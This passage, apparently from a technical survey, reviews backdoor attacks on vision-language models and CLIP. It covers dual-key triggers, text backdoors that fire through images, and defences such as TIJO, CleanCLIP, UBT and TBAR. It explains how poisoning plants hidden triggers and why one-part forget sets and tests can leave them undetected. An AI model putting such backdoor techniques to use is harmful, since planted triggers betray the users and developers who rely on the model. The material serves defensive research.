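| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 98.3% | 0.7% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 95.7% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The one-part examples gave Qwen2.5-VL a nearly perfect dual-key backdoor. In LLaVA-1.5 they weakened the backdoor, and most of what remained still depended on the text. *BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still dominates the image even with the extra examples. That is fair for this attack on LLaVA-1.5 but overstated for Qwen2.5-VL. The vision encoder was frozen in these experiments, as the object detector was in the earlier ones, so the imbalance may be smaller when an attacker can also train the visual component.

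One result in the benchmark faintly resembles an either-part backdoor. In tests on Qwen2.5-VL where the goal was to replace one concept with another, the adapted dual-key attack without one-part examples worked on 14.5% of inputs with the text part, 11.2% with the picture part and 26.5% with both. But the model also gave the target output on 4.8% of inputs with no trigger, and the attack failed on nearly three quarters of inputs even with both parts, so it is a poor example of any rule for combining them.

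A trigger with two parts doesn't always make a dual-key backdoor. If the attacker left out training examples with only one part of the trigger, the text alone may activate the backdoor, and the image patch may have no effect. A defender could then use the methods for text backdoors.

### The TrojVQA collection

Walmer and colleagues released TrojVQA, a set of 840 models for testing defences. Of these, 240 are clean, 240 have dual-key backdoors, and 360 have single-part backdoors, with 120 each using solid patches, tuned patches and words. The models combine ten question-answering architectures with four object detectors, and the triggers and target outputs vary.

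The dual-key backdoors in the collection are less reliable than the best one from the first experiments. Their attack success rate (ASR) averaged 91.8% with tuned patches and 77.2% with solid patches. Larger models tended to be better at activating the backdoor only when both parts of the trigger were present. With the same detector and tuned patches, the trigger word alone activated the backdoor on 12.2% of inputs in the smallest architecture and 7.2% in a much larger one, although the ASR with both parts was about 88% in each.

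Walmer and colleagues also tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones by the sizes of the weights in the last layer. Simple classifiers achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.53 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores within single architectures ranged from guessing to perfect, but each of those tests used only a tenth as many models, so the results were noisier. Single-part backdoors were just as hard to detect, so the difficulty isn't specific to dual-key triggers. ULRL measures how far last-layer weights move during unlearning and ignores their original size, so these results don't test it directly.

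### Why one part gives almost no signal

Suppose a defender has discovered the word but doesn't know about the patch. They build a forget set by adding the word to 1,000 ordinary questions and leaving the photographs unchanged. With the best backdoor in the experiments of Walmer and colleagues, the model would answer "wallet" to about 11 of these questions and treat the rest as ordinary. It would give that answer about twice in 1,000 questions if the defender knew only the patch, and about 983 times if they knew both parts.

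Most training uses small batches of examples. The chance that a batch of 64 examples with the word contains no "wallet" answer is 0.989⁶⁴, or about one half. For the patch alone, it is nearly 90%. The forgetting loss determines what the model learns from such batches, and the main kinds of loss fail in different ways.

Some methods, such as TICU, train the model to give the same output distribution with the trigger as without it. The model already does this on nearly all of these examples, so the divergence between the two distributions is close to zero, its minimum. The gradient is therefore also close to zero, and the weights hardly change.

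A defender can also keep the trigger on the input and train towards the correct answer. The model gets many ordinary questions wrong too, so this loss isn't zero, but on the 989 normal examples its gradient only trains the model further on question answering. The 11 faulty examples have a disproportionate effect, because the loss is steepest where the model is confidently wrong. But the model can correct them and still keep the backdoor, just by becoming stricter about requiring the patch before it answers "wallet".

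The attacker's own one-part examples taught the model the same thing. A question with the trigger word, an unpatched photograph and the correct answer would look the same in the attacker's poisoned data as in this defender's forget set. In the experiments with the tuned patch, adding such examples reduced the ASR for the word alone from 98.2% to 1.1% and left the ASR for the full trigger at 98.3%. A defender who trained on them might therefore restrict the backdoor to the full trigger without removing it.

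Walmer and colleagues also trained their models on examples with both parts, which kept the backdoor strong. A defender would not, so the backdoor might fade. *BackdoorVLM* gives some reason to think it could, because adding one-part examples sometimes weakened the response to the full trigger even while the poisoned examples were still in the data. In one attack on LLaVA-1.5, where the backdoor made the model follow harmful requests, the ASR with both parts fell from 99.9% to 24.0%. Neither study tested whether a finished dual-key backdoor can be unlearned with one part, so the prediction that most of it would survive is an inference from how the models were trained.

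With gradient ascent, the defender would label the 1,000 questions "wallet" and raise the loss −log p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the model's score for "wallet" is p − 1, so each step lowers that score at nearly full strength on the 989 normal examples, where p is already near zero. These examples contain no information about the patch, and the easiest way to raise the loss on them may be to stop answering "wallet" to anything. That could reduce the ASR with the full trigger, but it would also eliminate every correct answer about a real wallet.

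The same lack of signal affects testing. Before unlearning, the ASR for the word alone is 1.1%. If it falls to 0.3% afterwards, the defender may report a successful removal, although the full trigger could still work as well as before. Attention maps can mislead in the same way. In Walmer and colleagues' examples of tuned patches, the models attend closely to the patch when the question contains the word, and otherwise attend to the objects they need to answer the question.

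A dual-key backdoor is easier for a defender to deal with when the model has learned it badly. In the attack that uses a magenta square as the visual trigger, the trigger word without the square still produces "wallet" in about 227 of 1,000 cases, often enough for a defender to notice and train on. The argument that defenders lack a signal therefore applies most strongly to the attacks that worked best.

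To get a full signal, the defender needs both parts of the trigger together in the forget set. TIJO, described in the next section, tries to reconstruct them together. Partial triggers are useful instead as preservation examples, which a later section covers. The argument doesn't depend on the inputs being images and text, so it should also hold for sound and video, or for a camera and LiDAR, as long as the backdoor requires both inputs.

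### Activation through a modality that was never poisoned

In LLaVA and similar chatbots, the language model processes image and text vectors as one sequence. If a text backdoor responds to a certain vector wherever it appears in the sequence, an image that produces a close enough vector should also activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this.

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in 13 open models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, using four types of text trigger and four target behaviours, for 208 combinations. The behaviours were refusing to answer, expressing negative sentiment, complying with harmful requests, and skewing a sentiment-classification task. The training data contained no pictures, and the vision encoders remained unchanged. The table shows how often some of these models refused an ordinary prompt shown with a plain black picture,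 after training with the simplest trigger, a single word. The last row is a model with a different architecture, tested for comparison.

| Model | No trigger | Trigger in the text | Trigger through the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (3B) | 2.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| InternVL-3 (14B) | 16.0% | 100% | 93.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | 6.5% | 100% | 51.5% |
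| Qwen-2.5-VL (7B) | 2.5% | 99.5% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | 3.5% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 10.0% | 98.0% | 9.5% |

For this trigger and behaviour, the average rate of the behaviour across the 13 main models rose from 12% without a trigger to 67% with the trigger in the picture. The other three types of trigger carried over less well, raising refusals by an average of 21 to 32 percentage points. The target behaviour became more common in roughly four-fifths of all 208 combinations, though often by only a few percentage points.

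Where a vector comes from can therefore affect how the model responds. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) refused almost every prompt when the trigger word was in the text, but almost none when the trigger came through the picture. The two triggers could also interfere with each other. When LLaVA-1.6-Mistral was asked to describe real photographs, one backdoor worked every time with the text trigger alone, but only 3% of the time when the picture also carried a trigger. The truth table's last entry for this arrangement doesn't always hold.

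Some of the backdoors were also imprecise, causing refusals even without the trigger. Without it, InternVL-3 (2B) refused 3% of prompts that had no picture, but 28% when the researchers added a plain black picture. The 14B version refused every request to describe a photograph even without the trigger, so a picture trigger could not raise that rate. Backdoors trained only on text may behave unpredictably when the input includes a picture.

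It is also unclear how easily an attacker could use this. Wang and colleagues appear to have made their broadest measurements by changing the picture's vectors inside the model, which an attacker who can only submit pictures couldn't do. In a smaller test on eight backdoored models, they tried to alter each of 100 actual photographs so that it would activate the backdoor, within a fixed limit on computation. They succeeded with all 100 for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B), 83 and 48 for two small InternVL models, four each for two other models, and none for the remaining three. Some of these successes may reflect models' general fragility to altered pictures, as may the alternative triggers found by Abad and colleagues. The search also required the model's weights and knowledge of the original trigger, so it is mainly a concern for models whose weights are public.

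Llama-3.2 keeps the picture's vectors out of the word sequence and feeds them to the language model through separate cross-attention layers. With a black picture, the picture trigger changed the frequency of the target behaviour by less than four percentage points in all 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues suggest this separation as a possible defence. However, the evidence comes from one model, and some of its text backdoors barely worked with any picture present. One that produced negative sentiment 99.5% of the time without a picture did so only 20% of the time with a black one. The refusal backdoor in the table is better evidence, because its trigger word still worked 98% of the time and the picture trigger had no effect.

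Wang and colleagues didn't test unlearning in their main experiments, so the following points about removal are inferences. A defender who discovers the problem through a suspicious picture might retrain the vision encoder, which would probably stop that picture from working. But the encoder was already clean, and the rule is in the language model, so the text trigger would work as well as before. An attacker could also look for new pictures that work with the retrained encoder. A filter that checks only the text would not flag the prompt.

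Unlearning through text looks more promising because the word alone activates the backdoor nearly every time, so nearly every example in a text forget set shows the fault. It is unclear how much the model would learn from these examples. If training removes the response to the trigger's vector, the picture triggers should stop working too. If the model learns something narrower, such as ignoring that word in a written prompt, the picture triggers may still work. A test that uses only the text trigger would give the same low ASR in both cases.

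## Reconstructing a trigger with parts in several inputs

A defender who has never seen a dual-key trigger must reconstruct both parts before building a forget set. Searching one modality at a time doesn't work, because trigger inversion relies on repeatedly making small changes to a candidate pattern that make the target output more likely. When the questions lack the trigger word, even the attacker's exact patch barely affects the answer, so a search over images can't find changes that help. A search over words has the same problem when the images lack the patch.

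### How TIJO searches both inputs at once

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, look for the two parts together. The name is short for trigger inversion using joint optimization, and four members of the team had also worked on the dual-key attack. Their defender has the model's weights and a few clean pictures with questions, but doesn't know the trigger or the target output. For a suspected answer c, the method solves:

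minimise over w and v: average of loss(f(w + q, D(x) + v), c)

Here x is a clean picture and q is its question. The object detector D turns the picture into 36 vectors, one for each region it selects, and the network f answers the question using these vectors. The search puts one token w at the front of the question, adds one pattern v to the vectors, and looks for the w and v that make f answer c on all the clean examples. The weights stay fixed.

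The pattern v is a list of ordinary numbers, so gradient descent can adjust it a little at a time. A token can't change a little, because no word lies halfway between "what" and "consider". TIJO deals with this by a technique from earlier work on text models. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the current token's vector e(w), then gives every token i in the vocabulary a score:

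score(i) = [e(i) − e(w)] · g

The score estimates how much the loss would change if token i replaced the current token, w, and TIJO chooses the token with the lowest score. Suppose g is (2, −1) and the vector for "consider" differs from the vector for w by (−0.3, 0.4). The score is −1.0, so the swap should lower the loss by about 1. This estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between the two tokens, which can be badly wrong when they are far apart, so TIJO recalculates it at every step. It takes at most 15 steps for each suspected answer.

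A joint search starts with neither part of the trigger, so it isn't obvious that it should make any progress. Sur and colleagues show that it usually does but don't explain why. It probably works because a trained network only approximately follows the rule that both parts must be present. A rough pattern and a related word may together make the target answer slightly more likely, and improving either one then gives a clearer gradient for the other.

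The team first tried to reconstruct the patch in the picture's pixels, as Neural Cleanse does. This failed because changing the candidate patch has no effect on the answer if the object detector doesn't select a region containing it. Forcing the detector to include such a region didn't help, because its output may retain nothing useful from a random patch, and the gradient vanishes. Walmer and colleagues had run into the same problem when designing attacks, because the detector missed their plain squares. TIJO instead searches for v among the detector's output vectors, which bypasses the detector. It can do this because it assumes that the detector is clean and the backdoor is in f.

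The defender repeats the whole search for every answer the model can give and keeps the answer with the lowest final loss. If the model is backdoored, the loss for the attacker's answer should fall almost to zero, which should not happen for any answer in a clean model.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then uses the lowest loss to classify the model as clean or backdoored. Sur and colleagues trained it on models from the TrojVQA collection whose status they already knew. A company with one suspicious model would have to build such a collection or guess the cut-off.

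### How well the joint search works

These are areas under the ROC curve (AUC) for telling backdoored models from clean ones. The last column gives the best result among three earlier methods: Neural Cleanse, its extension TABOR, and a text method called DBS.

| Trigger in the backdoored models | Text search only | Vision search only | Joint search | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-key, all patches | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
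| Dual-key, solid patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Dual-key, tuned patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Word only | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Solid patch only | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Tuned patch only | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On dual-key models, every method that searches a single modality does little better than guessing, and the joint search does far better. Sur and colleagues report an improvement in AUC from 0.6 to 0.92, but the 0.6 comes from the analysis of last-layer weights that Walmer and colleagues had tried. The vision-only search by Sur and colleagues, at 0.67, is a better baseline because it differs from the full method only in leaving the text alone. Even with the joint search, the classifier still got only 85.6% of the models right at the best cut-off.

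The joint search also finds triggers confined to one modality, so a defender doesn't need to know beforehand where the trigger is. It is somewhat less accurate than TABOR on tuned patches, scoring 0.95 compared with TABOR's 0.99.

In the table, the text search does worse than the vision search on dual-key models, which is odd because the word alone sets off the backdoor far more often than the patch alone. Sur and colleagues attribute the vision search's score of 0.67 to a few architectures in which backdoored and clean models happened to end with different losses, although the search hadn't fully converged. The score is therefore poor evidence that the search was finding the patch. In the text search, a word that works on only a fifth of questions probably doesn't lower the loss enough, because the loss is averaged over all of them.

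TIJO detected dual-key models better when it added the pattern v to all 36 image regions, with an AUC of 0.92, than when it added v only to the region that the detector ranked highest, with an AUC of 0.72. The team explains that the search is more likely to find the trigger when it uses every region. But an attacker's small patch would normally affect only some of the regions, so the pattern that TIJO recovers is a stronger and less realistic disturbance than the real trigger.

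### Clean models that look backdoored

Some clean models in the collection also reached a loss near zero, because a suitable token and pattern could force them to one answer even without a planted backdoor. Sur and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and found them mostly in three of the ten architectures. They also tried classifying models by the share of clean inputs that the reconstructed trigger switched to the suspected answer. For the joint search this gave an AUC of only 0.53, because feature patterns could switch the answers of clean models too.

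The same problem occurs in other kinds of model. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. They trace natural triggers to shortcuts in the training data, as when a model always associates cows with grass. If grass alone can make the model identify a cow, a trigger search will find something grass-like and report a backdoor.

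One method from that programme, Ex-Ray, compares a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs should swap the classifier's answers. A recovered "trigger" that amounts to the second person's nose is therefore a natural difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray discards it. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%. The check needs clean samples of both classes, which would be harder to get for a model that answers open questions.

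Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found natural triggers, which nobody had planted, in the text encoder of OpenAI's official CLIP. Their method, AMDET, searches for a vector that dominates the encoder's output when inserted into any prompt. When they passed the vector found in CLIP to an image generator, the generator produced nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. AMDET distinguishes planted from natural triggers by how the loss changes around the solution. The loss tends to rise smoothly around planted triggers and change irregularly around natural ones.

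The filter helps but lets some natural triggers through. In one test on CLIP, AMDET caught 92% of the backdoored models, and about one in eight of the models it flagged was clean. The experiments used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. If only one in a hundred downloaded models had a backdoor, roughly nine in ten flagged models would be clean at the same error rates.

False alarms could do more harm in unlearning than in detection. A backdoored model can have natural triggers as well as the planted one, and the search keeps whichever gives the lowest loss. If it keeps a natural trigger, the defender will build a forget set from it, see the reconstructed pattern stop working, and leave the backdoor in place. Sur and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen, so the risk is an inference from their findings in clean models.

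### From a reconstructed trigger to a forget set

TIJO stops after classifying the model and doesn't change its weights. Sur and colleagues didn't test whether the triggers it recovers are good enough for unlearning, but they published some relevant measurements.

The reconstructed text part of the trigger looks usable. In dual-key models, the recovered token matched the attacker's word 75.6% of the time, compared with 95% when the trigger was a word alone. Some of the dual-key misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder" or "horrifying" for "terrifying", while others were unrelated, such as "nasa" for "stool".

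The visual part is harder to use. The team tried to turn each feature pattern back into an image patch. Many of the results resembled the attacker's patch, but when combined with the recovered word, the reconstructed patches activated dual-key backdoors on at most 27% of inputs for any architecture and type of patch, and usually on close to none. Adding them to photographs would help a defender little more than knowing the word alone.

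The feature pattern itself works much better. In the six smaller or older architectures, adding it to the detector's output along with the recovered word activated the dual-key backdoor on 64% to 98% of inputs, depending on the architecture and patch type. In the other four, which come from the MCAN and NAS families, it did so on 26% to 61%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the same small set of clean examples used in the search.

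If the detector is clean and stays frozen, unlearning changes only f, which receives the detector's vectors, not the picture. A forget example can therefore use vectors in place of a picture. The defender could take the detector's 36 vectors for an ordinary photograph, add the pattern to each, put the recovered word in front of the question, and train f to give the correct answer.

It might not remove the real backdoor. No real photograph shifts all 36 vectors by the same amount, so f could learn to ignore this shift and still respond to the patch. The pattern might also be a natural trigger. A convincing test would be to unlearn with the reconstructed pair and then measure the attack success rate (ASR) with the attacker's own patch and word. The TrojVQA collection has everything needed for this test.

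Work on triggers in a single modality is somewhat encouraging. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP models with untouched encoders and a backdoor in a small added network that adjusts the text prompts to each image. For each class, they used 1,000 unrelated photographs to search for a faint disturbance across the whole image that would make the model predict that class. They classified 47 of 50 models correctly. They then trained the backdoored models on disturbed images with the true labels, which reduced the attack success rate to below 10% while keeping clean accuracy within one percentage point of its original value.

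Reese and colleagues describe two more cases. In the first, repairing models with triggers recovered by DBS reduced the ASR of text backdoors from 98.7% to 5.8%. In the second, FeatureRE, which searches an image classifier's internal features much as TIJO searches the detector's, reduced the ASR to 0.26% while preserving ordinary accuracy. So a reconstruction doesn't have to be exact or in pixels. But each of these triggers was in a single modality, and Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be sure that nothing remains.

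### What the search costs

The computation TIJO needs is roughly the number of possible answers, times the steps for each answer, times the computation per step. It takes only 10 to 15 steps per answer, compared with 80 to 100 for DBS. The number of answers is harder to reduce, but the defender doesn't have to give them all equal effort. The K-Arm method, also from the IARPA programme, works on one label at a time and prioritises those whose triggers are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that invert a trigger for every label. The idea doesn't seem specific to images, so it might speed up TIJO too.

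Longer text triggers are hard to find by trying every combination of tokens. A trigger of k tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens has V^k candidates, which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ for a three-token trigger and CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A search that uses gradients doesn't have to try them all, but the tested version of TIJO looks for only a single token.

DBS makes the text search continuous by allowing weighted blends of all the tokens, then gradually forces the blend towards one real token. AMDET accepts any vector, not just a real token, which makes the search easier. AMDET's detection rate stayed above 90% for triggers of up to 15 tokens. But the result can't be typed into a prompt, so, like TIJO's feature pattern, it could go into a forget set only as a vector inserted inside the model.

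A third modality would add another unknown to the same optimisation. Each step would take somewhat more compute, but the number of steps needn't multiply. The defender also wouldn't have to search each of the seven combinations of modalities separately, as long as the joint search still found triggers that use only one or two. The greater risk is that the search never makes progress. If a backdoor needs a patch, a word and a sound, the gradient for each part stays weak until the other two are roughly right. This is an inference from the two-part case.

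Some backdoors that seem to need several inputs use only one. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports this for image-generating diffusion models trained with triggers in both text and images. In one setting, the text trigger's measured contribution to the backdoor was 0.97 and the image trigger's was 0.006. A text search might well be enough for such a model, as it might be for a dual-key attack trained without one-part examples. But the defender can't know this in advance, and a failed text search wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

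Free-text output removes the list of answers that TIJO goes through. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, get around this for CLIP by searching for the target text and an image trigger at the same time. An unknown target text is just an unknown point in CLIP's shared space of picture and text vectors. The search begins at the average of all the words in CLIP's vocabulary and solves:

minimise over m, p and z: (1 − average cosine between triggered pictures and z) + λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖z − z₀‖₂

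Here m and p are a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, z is the vector of the target text, and z₀ is the starting point. In a model whose target was "airplanes", that word rose from rank 34,662 to first after one round. In their main tests, Zhu and colleagues detected 46 of 50 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of 50 clean ones. A scan took under ten minutes, and they estimate that Neural Cleanse would need about 20 days to scan the same vocabulary.

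The "jointly" in *SEER*'s full title refers to searching for a trigger and its target together. TIJO searches for two parts of a trigger, but every trigger in the *SEER* experiments was in the image alone, so *SEER* doesn't solve the dual-key problem. *InverTune* (2025), which the next section covers, also reconstructs image triggers for CLIP. A search could in principle vary the image, the input text and the target together, but the shared space that makes the target easy to search for is particular to models like CLIP.

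A chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens rather than a point in a shared space, and the attacker's rule may not produce a fixed answer. A backdoor that swaps one concept for another, for example, produces a different sentence for every picture. The defender could search for a trigger for each of a few suspicious behaviours, such as refusing to answer, but would miss any behaviour not on the list. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

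*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching for a trigger. It gives a suspect chatbot ordinary pictures, measures how the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over them, and compares the result with the same measurement from the developer's official version. Across two kinds of model and three attacks, the average F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, was 98.5%. A scan took 4.37 seconds on four graphics processors. But the method doesn't recover a trigger or a target output, so a positive result gives a defender nothing to put in a forget set.

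## Removing backdoors from image and text encoders

Removing a backdoor with a forget set, whether its triggers are real or reconstructed, means using the set to change the model's weights. Among multimodal models, researchers have tried this most often on CLIP, which is also one of the simplest because it has no fusion network after its two encoders.

### What a backdoor does to the alignment

CLIP learns from batches of N pictures with their captions. For each batch, training lowers this loss:

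loss = −(1/2N) × sum over i of [log(exp(S(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ)) + log(exp(S(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(Iⱼ, Tᵢ)/τ))]

S(I, T) is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the caption's vector. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss penalises a mismatched pair that is nearly as similar as the correct pair. The first logarithm compares one picture with every caption in the batch, and the second compares one caption with every picture.

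An attacker adds pairs in which the picture has the trigger and the caption describes the target, such as a banana. Training uses the same loss for these pairs as for any others, so it moves the embeddings of pictures with the trigger towards those of captions about bananas. In most of the experiments below, the researchers added about 1,500 such pairs to 500,000 ordinary ones from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of web pictures with captions, and fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on the mixture.

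*InverTune*, published at the NDSS security conference in 2026, measures the effect of a backdoor in a model whose target was "mushroom". Triggered pictures from nine other classes had similarities of 0.23 to 0.24 with the text for "mushroom", and only 0.08 to 0.14 with the text for their own class. However, the triggered pictures formed their own cluster, and at most 0.1% of them lay nearest to real pictures of mushrooms.

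So the encoder has learned to send triggered pictures to a separate region that happens to lie close to the mushroom captions, rather than learning that the trigger looks like a mushroom. Ordinary pictures of mushrooms are somewhere else, which may be why some of the methods below can remove a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. That explanation is an inference from the measurements.

### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

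CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2023, is the oldest of the four methods in this section and the usual baseline for the others. The defender needs no triggered examples and simply trains the suspect model further on clean pairs, with an extra term in the loss:

loss = λ₁ × CLIP loss + λ₂ × self-supervised loss

The self-supervised loss has the same form as the CLIP loss, but it pairs each picture or caption with an altered copy of itself. The CLIP loss only trains the model to match pictures with their captions, while this extra term ties each vector to the content of the picture or caption it represents. None of the training pictures contains the trigger, so the method weakens the backdoor only indirectly.

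Abdelraheem and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs, ten passes over the data and both weights set to 1. To measure the effect of the extra term, they also ran the same training without it. On ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, a backdoor triggered by a patch of random noise had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 58.0% and CleanCLIP reduced it to 1.4%, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

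CleanCLIP did much worse against BadCLIP, a stronger attack in which the attacker optimises a patch to bring triggered images close to the target. BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) on the same model was still 73.6% after CleanCLIP.

The training also made the model less accurate on ordinary images. When CleanCLIP removed the noise-patch backdoor from ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 51.4% on ImageNet (a standard test with 1,000 classes of photograph) and from 63.8% to 48.4% on CIFAR-100, a different set of pictures. Ten passes over 100,000 pairs, a small set compared with the 400 million from which CLIP originally learned, seem to have overwritten some of the model's knowledge.

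### Finding the poisoned pairs and unlearning their captions

A defender who still has the poisoned training set can look for the poisoned pairs directly. *Unlearning Backdoor Threats* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called UBT for this case, and the same group developed it further in a longer paper, *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024). They assume the defender runs a training platform and so has the whole training set and a clean CLIP from before the attack.

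The defender first uses the clean CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, then marks the lowest-scoring 1% of pairs as suspicious. A photograph of a dog with a caption about bananas gets a low score, but so do many unpoisoned pairs with odd captions. Out of 500,000 pairs, this step selects 5,000, of which at most 1,500 can be poisoned.

To separate the poisoned pairs from the honest ones, the defender makes a temporary copy of the backdoored model and exaggerates its backdoor. The copy trains on this loss:

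average over suspicious pairs of [S(I, T) − 1]² + CLIP loss on all other pairs

The squared term pulls every suspicious picture towards its own caption. The backdoor already does this for poisoned pairs, so they respond more strongly. In a test with 1,000 poisoned pairs, their average similarity rose to about 0.94, compared with 0.76 for the honest pairs. Without the CLIP loss on the other pairs, the two groups overlapped. (The first paper prints +1 where the longer one has −1. The plus sign would push the similarities down, contrary to the description in both papers.)

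The defender then ranks the suspicious pairs by their similarity in this copy and keeps the top 71 (about √5,000), nearly all of which should be poisoned. Since their captions all describe the same target, the defender can combine each of the 71 pictures with each of the 71 captions to get about 5,000 pairs for the forget set.

The "token-level" part concerns the captions. An attribution method estimates how much each token contributes to the match between picture and caption, and the defender adds copies of the captions that keep only the tokens with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues' reason for working on the text is that a trigger blended into the whole picture is hard to isolate, while a caption comes in separate pieces. Finally, the original backdoored model trains to lower:

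average over the forget set of S(I, T)

Cosine similarity can't fall below −1, so this loss has a lower bound, unlike the loss in ordinary gradient ascent. It is still untargeted and has no preservation term, so clean accuracy depends on keeping clean pairs out of the forget set and stopping after a few passes.

Moving either the picture's vector or the caption's vector can lower the loss. If the caption vectors move, pictures of real bananas may no longer match them. Overall ImageNet accuracy would barely change, because getting every image in one of the 1,000 classes wrong lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yu's separate check of accuracy on the target class would be useful here.

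Liu and colleagues cut the ASR of the noise patch from 80.9% to 0%, of a noise pattern blended over the whole picture from 98.0% to 0.1%, and of a faint wave pattern from 90.9% to 0.3%. They had the least success with SSBA, an attack whose trigger is harder to see, which still had an ASR of 4.3%. Clean accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points in any of these tests.

Most of the improvement comes from how the pairs are selected. Plain gradient ascent on the same pairs, without the token step, gave an ASR of 0.01% for the noise patch and 0.16% for the blended pattern. ABL, an older method, unlearned all the suspicious pairs without sorting them further. This raised the noise patch's ASR from 80.9% to 89.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that clean pairs in the forget set obscured the backdoor, while poisoned pairs in the rest of the training data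 reinforced it.

The method takes more computation than its small forget set suggests. The exaggeration step takes five passes over all 500,000 pairs, while the attack itself took three. A defender with a clean CLIP and the full training set could instead throw out the suspicious 1% and repeat the fine-tuning with less computation, though this would fail if enough poisoned pairs had escaped the first filter. The selection also assumes that the attacker used more than 71 poisoned pairs, because otherwise it would include clean pairs.

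### Subtracting the trigger from the weights

TBAR, short for trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic, is the method that Abdelraheem and colleagues propose as an alternative to gradient ascent. It begins with what looks like a mistake. The defender takes the backdoored model and trains it *further* on triggered examples with the attacker's target output, so the backdoor gets stronger. Then they measure how the weights changed and move the original weights the opposite way:

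τ = θ₊ − θ_b

θ_new = θ_b − α × τ

Here θ_b denotes the backdoored model's weights and θ₊ the weights after the extra training. Their difference, τ = θ₊ − θ_b, is a task vector, a term from earlier work on model editing for the change in a model's weights when it learns one task. This τ is not the temperature in CLIP's loss. The scaling factor α sets how much of τ to subtract from θ_b. If the extra training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and α is 3, the new weight is 0.50 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.44.

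Unlike gradient ascent, training towards the target output has a natural stopping point, because the loss approaches zero once the model gives that output every time. The defender then only has to choose how far to move along a single direction. Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute TBAR's stability to this restriction.

#### Why subtraction might work

Subtracting τ removes only the backdoor if the model has weight disentanglement. Suppose the attacker's fine-tuning added one vector to the weights for the ordinary task and another for the trigger. With disentanglement, the first vector affects the model's output only on clean pictures, and the second only on pictures that contain the trigger.

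To test this, Abdelraheem and colleagues compared the predictions of models that had one of the vectors with those of a model that had both. The predictions rarely differed over a wide range of scaling factors. Part of this result follows from how they defined the clean vector, which was whatever remained after removing the scaled trigger vector. The model with only the clean vector is therefore, at normal scale, the one that TBAR produces, and its agreement with the backdoored model on clean pictures only repeats the finding that TBAR preserves accuracy. The result on triggered pictures is more informative. Adding only the trigger vector to the original CLIP gave mostly the same predictions as the full backdoored model.

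#### A worked example

For one experiment with a frozen text encoder, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet pictures, 3% of them poisoned with a noise patch. The forget set contained 2,000 triggered pictures. These are averages over four runs:

| ImageNet, patch trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | not applicable | 59.58% |
| Backdoored model | 93.56% | 67.23% |
| After TBAR | 1.96% | 63.85% |

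TBAR removed nearly all of the backdoor and kept 95% of the clean accuracy, but the accuracy loss looks larger when compared with the first row. Fine-tuning had improved accuracy by 7.65 points, and TBAR removed 3.38 of those points, or 44%. The remaining attack success rate also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Triggers that cover the whole picture were easier to remove. For warped pictures, the attack success rate on ImageNet fell from 99.9% to zero, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The patch trigger was harder to remove from a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the attack success rate was still 5.1% after removal, and accuracy fell by 9.5 points.

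#### Preservation through the scaling factor

The training step in TBAR has no preservation loss, so the defender preserves the model's other behaviour through the choice of α. They try a series of values, test each resulting model on clean validation pictures, and pick one that removes the backdoor without losing too much accuracy. If α is too small, some of the backdoor remains, and if it is too large, the subtraction starts to damage other behaviour. In the tests with the warped trigger, changing α by 10% in either direction made little difference.

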